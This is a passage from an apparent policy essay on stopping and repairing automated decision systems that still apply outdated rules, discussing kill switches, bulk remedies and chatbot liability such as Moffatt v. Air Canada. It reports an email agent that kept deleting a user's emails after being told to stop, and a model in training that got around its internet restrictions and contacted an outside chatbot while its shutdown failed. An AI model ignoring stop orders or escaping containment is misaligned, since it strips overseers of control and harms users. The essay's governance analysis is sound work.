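When a check finds decisions that still follow the old policy, someone must decide whether to keep the system running while a programmer repairs it. Organisations often make someone formally responsible for the system. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance for officials who commission Australian laws, requires a law that authorises automated decisions to identify, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for them. This is usually a minister or the head of the agency.

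A minister is too far from daily operations to stop a program at short notice on a weekend. For each system, the retailer should let the owner, the owner's deputy or the head of customer service stop it alone, without having to prove that it is at fault. Restarting it should require two people and a run in which every test case passes. If stopping a system requires more signatures than continuing, people will tend to wait. Australia's employment department took ten months to pause its cancellations after the first warning.

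The retailer also needs a way to stop the email agent that doesn't depend on the agent obeying. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails kept deleting them after she told it to stop, so the retailer should withdraw the email agent's permission to pay refunds and send messages rather than ask it to stop.

OpenAI has built a fast version of such a switch for its own research. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out how the company contains its most advanced models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives more detail on the system that this containment relies on. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system itself fails, output stops too.

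OpenAI's switch for stopping models in development is part of the shared infrastructure that runs them, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build one (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The Japanese news article attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to stored permissions, which the system checks only at intervals, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

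Stopping a system can take much longer than detecting a problem. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. An organisation that has never rehearsed a shutdown may discover such a failure only during an incident.

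We can learn little about ordinary policy changes from the 35 seconds. The count starts after somebody has decided to stop the model and ends when the model stops responding, whereas a policy change requires the model to apply a new rule. The figure covers research jobs on computers that OpenAI controls, but the retailer can't switch off its contractor's system. OpenAI's monitors also had to detect something more conspicuous than a refund on day 45.

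For most policies, stopping the system that quickly would also prevent few wrong decisions. At 168 wrong refunds a day, cutting the time to stop from one hour to 35 seconds prevents about seven of them, while finding the fault a week earlier prevents 1,176.

Stopping the whole system also creates problems, because it decides 1,400 of the retailer's requests a day. At five minutes each, staff would need about 117 hours a day to decide them by hand, which is the work of some 15 people. If the retailer stops only the decisions on days 31 to 60, staff have to handle 168 requests a day, which would take two people seven hours each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends planning for a partial stop like this. An agency can place an alert in the system as soon as a policy changes, turn off the parts that the change affects, and have trained officers decide those cases by hand and explain the results.

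The plan should also cover what happens to a case while it waits. A long pause does little harm to a job seeker whose cancellation is suspended, because she keeps her income, but suspending a refund keeps a customer's money from her. The retailer could promise her an answer within two working days and count her request from the day she made it.

### Finding the people affected and putting it right

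Stopping the system does not help the people whose cases it has already decided. A good log lets staff find those people with one query. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which version each system was running on each day, then recalculate every decision from the stored dates.

Some people won't appear in the records. If the chatbot told a customer in April that she was too late for a refund on a February purchase, she probably never asked for one. The retailer can search the chatbot's saved conversations and write to the customers it can identify. To reach the others, it has to put a notice on its website and in its shops.

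Suppose the engine gave everyone 30 days from 1 March, and the machines had wrongly refused 7,644 requests by 29 April. Reversing all the refusals at once is fairer and probably cheaper than inviting customers to appeal, because many would not appeal and each appeal would need a decision. The retailer should write to the customers, say that it made a mistake, and give them a new period, perhaps 30 days, to bring the coat back. Some will have given the coat away by then, and the retailer has to decide what to offer them.

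Mistakes in the customers' favour need different treatment. The retailer could try to recover refunds it paid on day 45, but the customers did nothing wrong, and chasing them would cost money and damage goodwill. I expect most boards would write the money off.

Government agencies may need a legal power to reverse decisions in bulk. After the Australian cancellations, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the agencies plan for large-scale remedies, which would be simpler for everyone, as well as case-by-case ones. Some laws let an official replace the computer's decision with a new one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) advises officials to decide in advance how such a power fits with the ordinary appeals system, including whether a person can challenge the new decision.

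Discretion makes decisions harder to repair in bulk, because nobody knows what an official would have decided. The employment department reviewed its 964 cases and recommended compensation for 651. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$452,000, roughly 1% of the A$44 million that the government later set aside for the whole repair. Some of those 313 people might have lost their payments lawfully anyway, but reviewing the cases took time and effort.

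### Liability for what a machine told a customer

A customer who relied on a stale rule may be entitled to compensation. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after the trip.

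Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

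Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, which together make the damages C$20 too low.)

Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong. It may have repeated an old policy or generated a false one, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The cause made no difference to the customer's claim. On the same reasoning, a shopper who buys a coat in March because the retailer's chatbot gives the return period as 60 days would have a good claim to return it on day 45, even if the returns page has the correct rule. A shopper who asked the chatbot only after buying the coat would have more trouble showing that she relied on its answer.

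The decision carries limited legal weight. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small-claims court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on its contract terms without producing them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) sees the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about simpler automated tools.

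Other courts have also been unwilling to treat software as responsible in its own right. About two weeks after *Moffatt*, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible for a false report that its software had generated about a company's finances. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable, but it suggests that people can bring claims against the supplier of a system as well as the company using it.

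The retailer should therefore expect to answer to its customers for the contractor's mistakes, and its contract with the contractor determines whether it can recover the money. That contract should set a deadline for installing rule changes, give the retailer access to the decision log and the right to halt late requests, and state who pays if the contractor misses the deadline.
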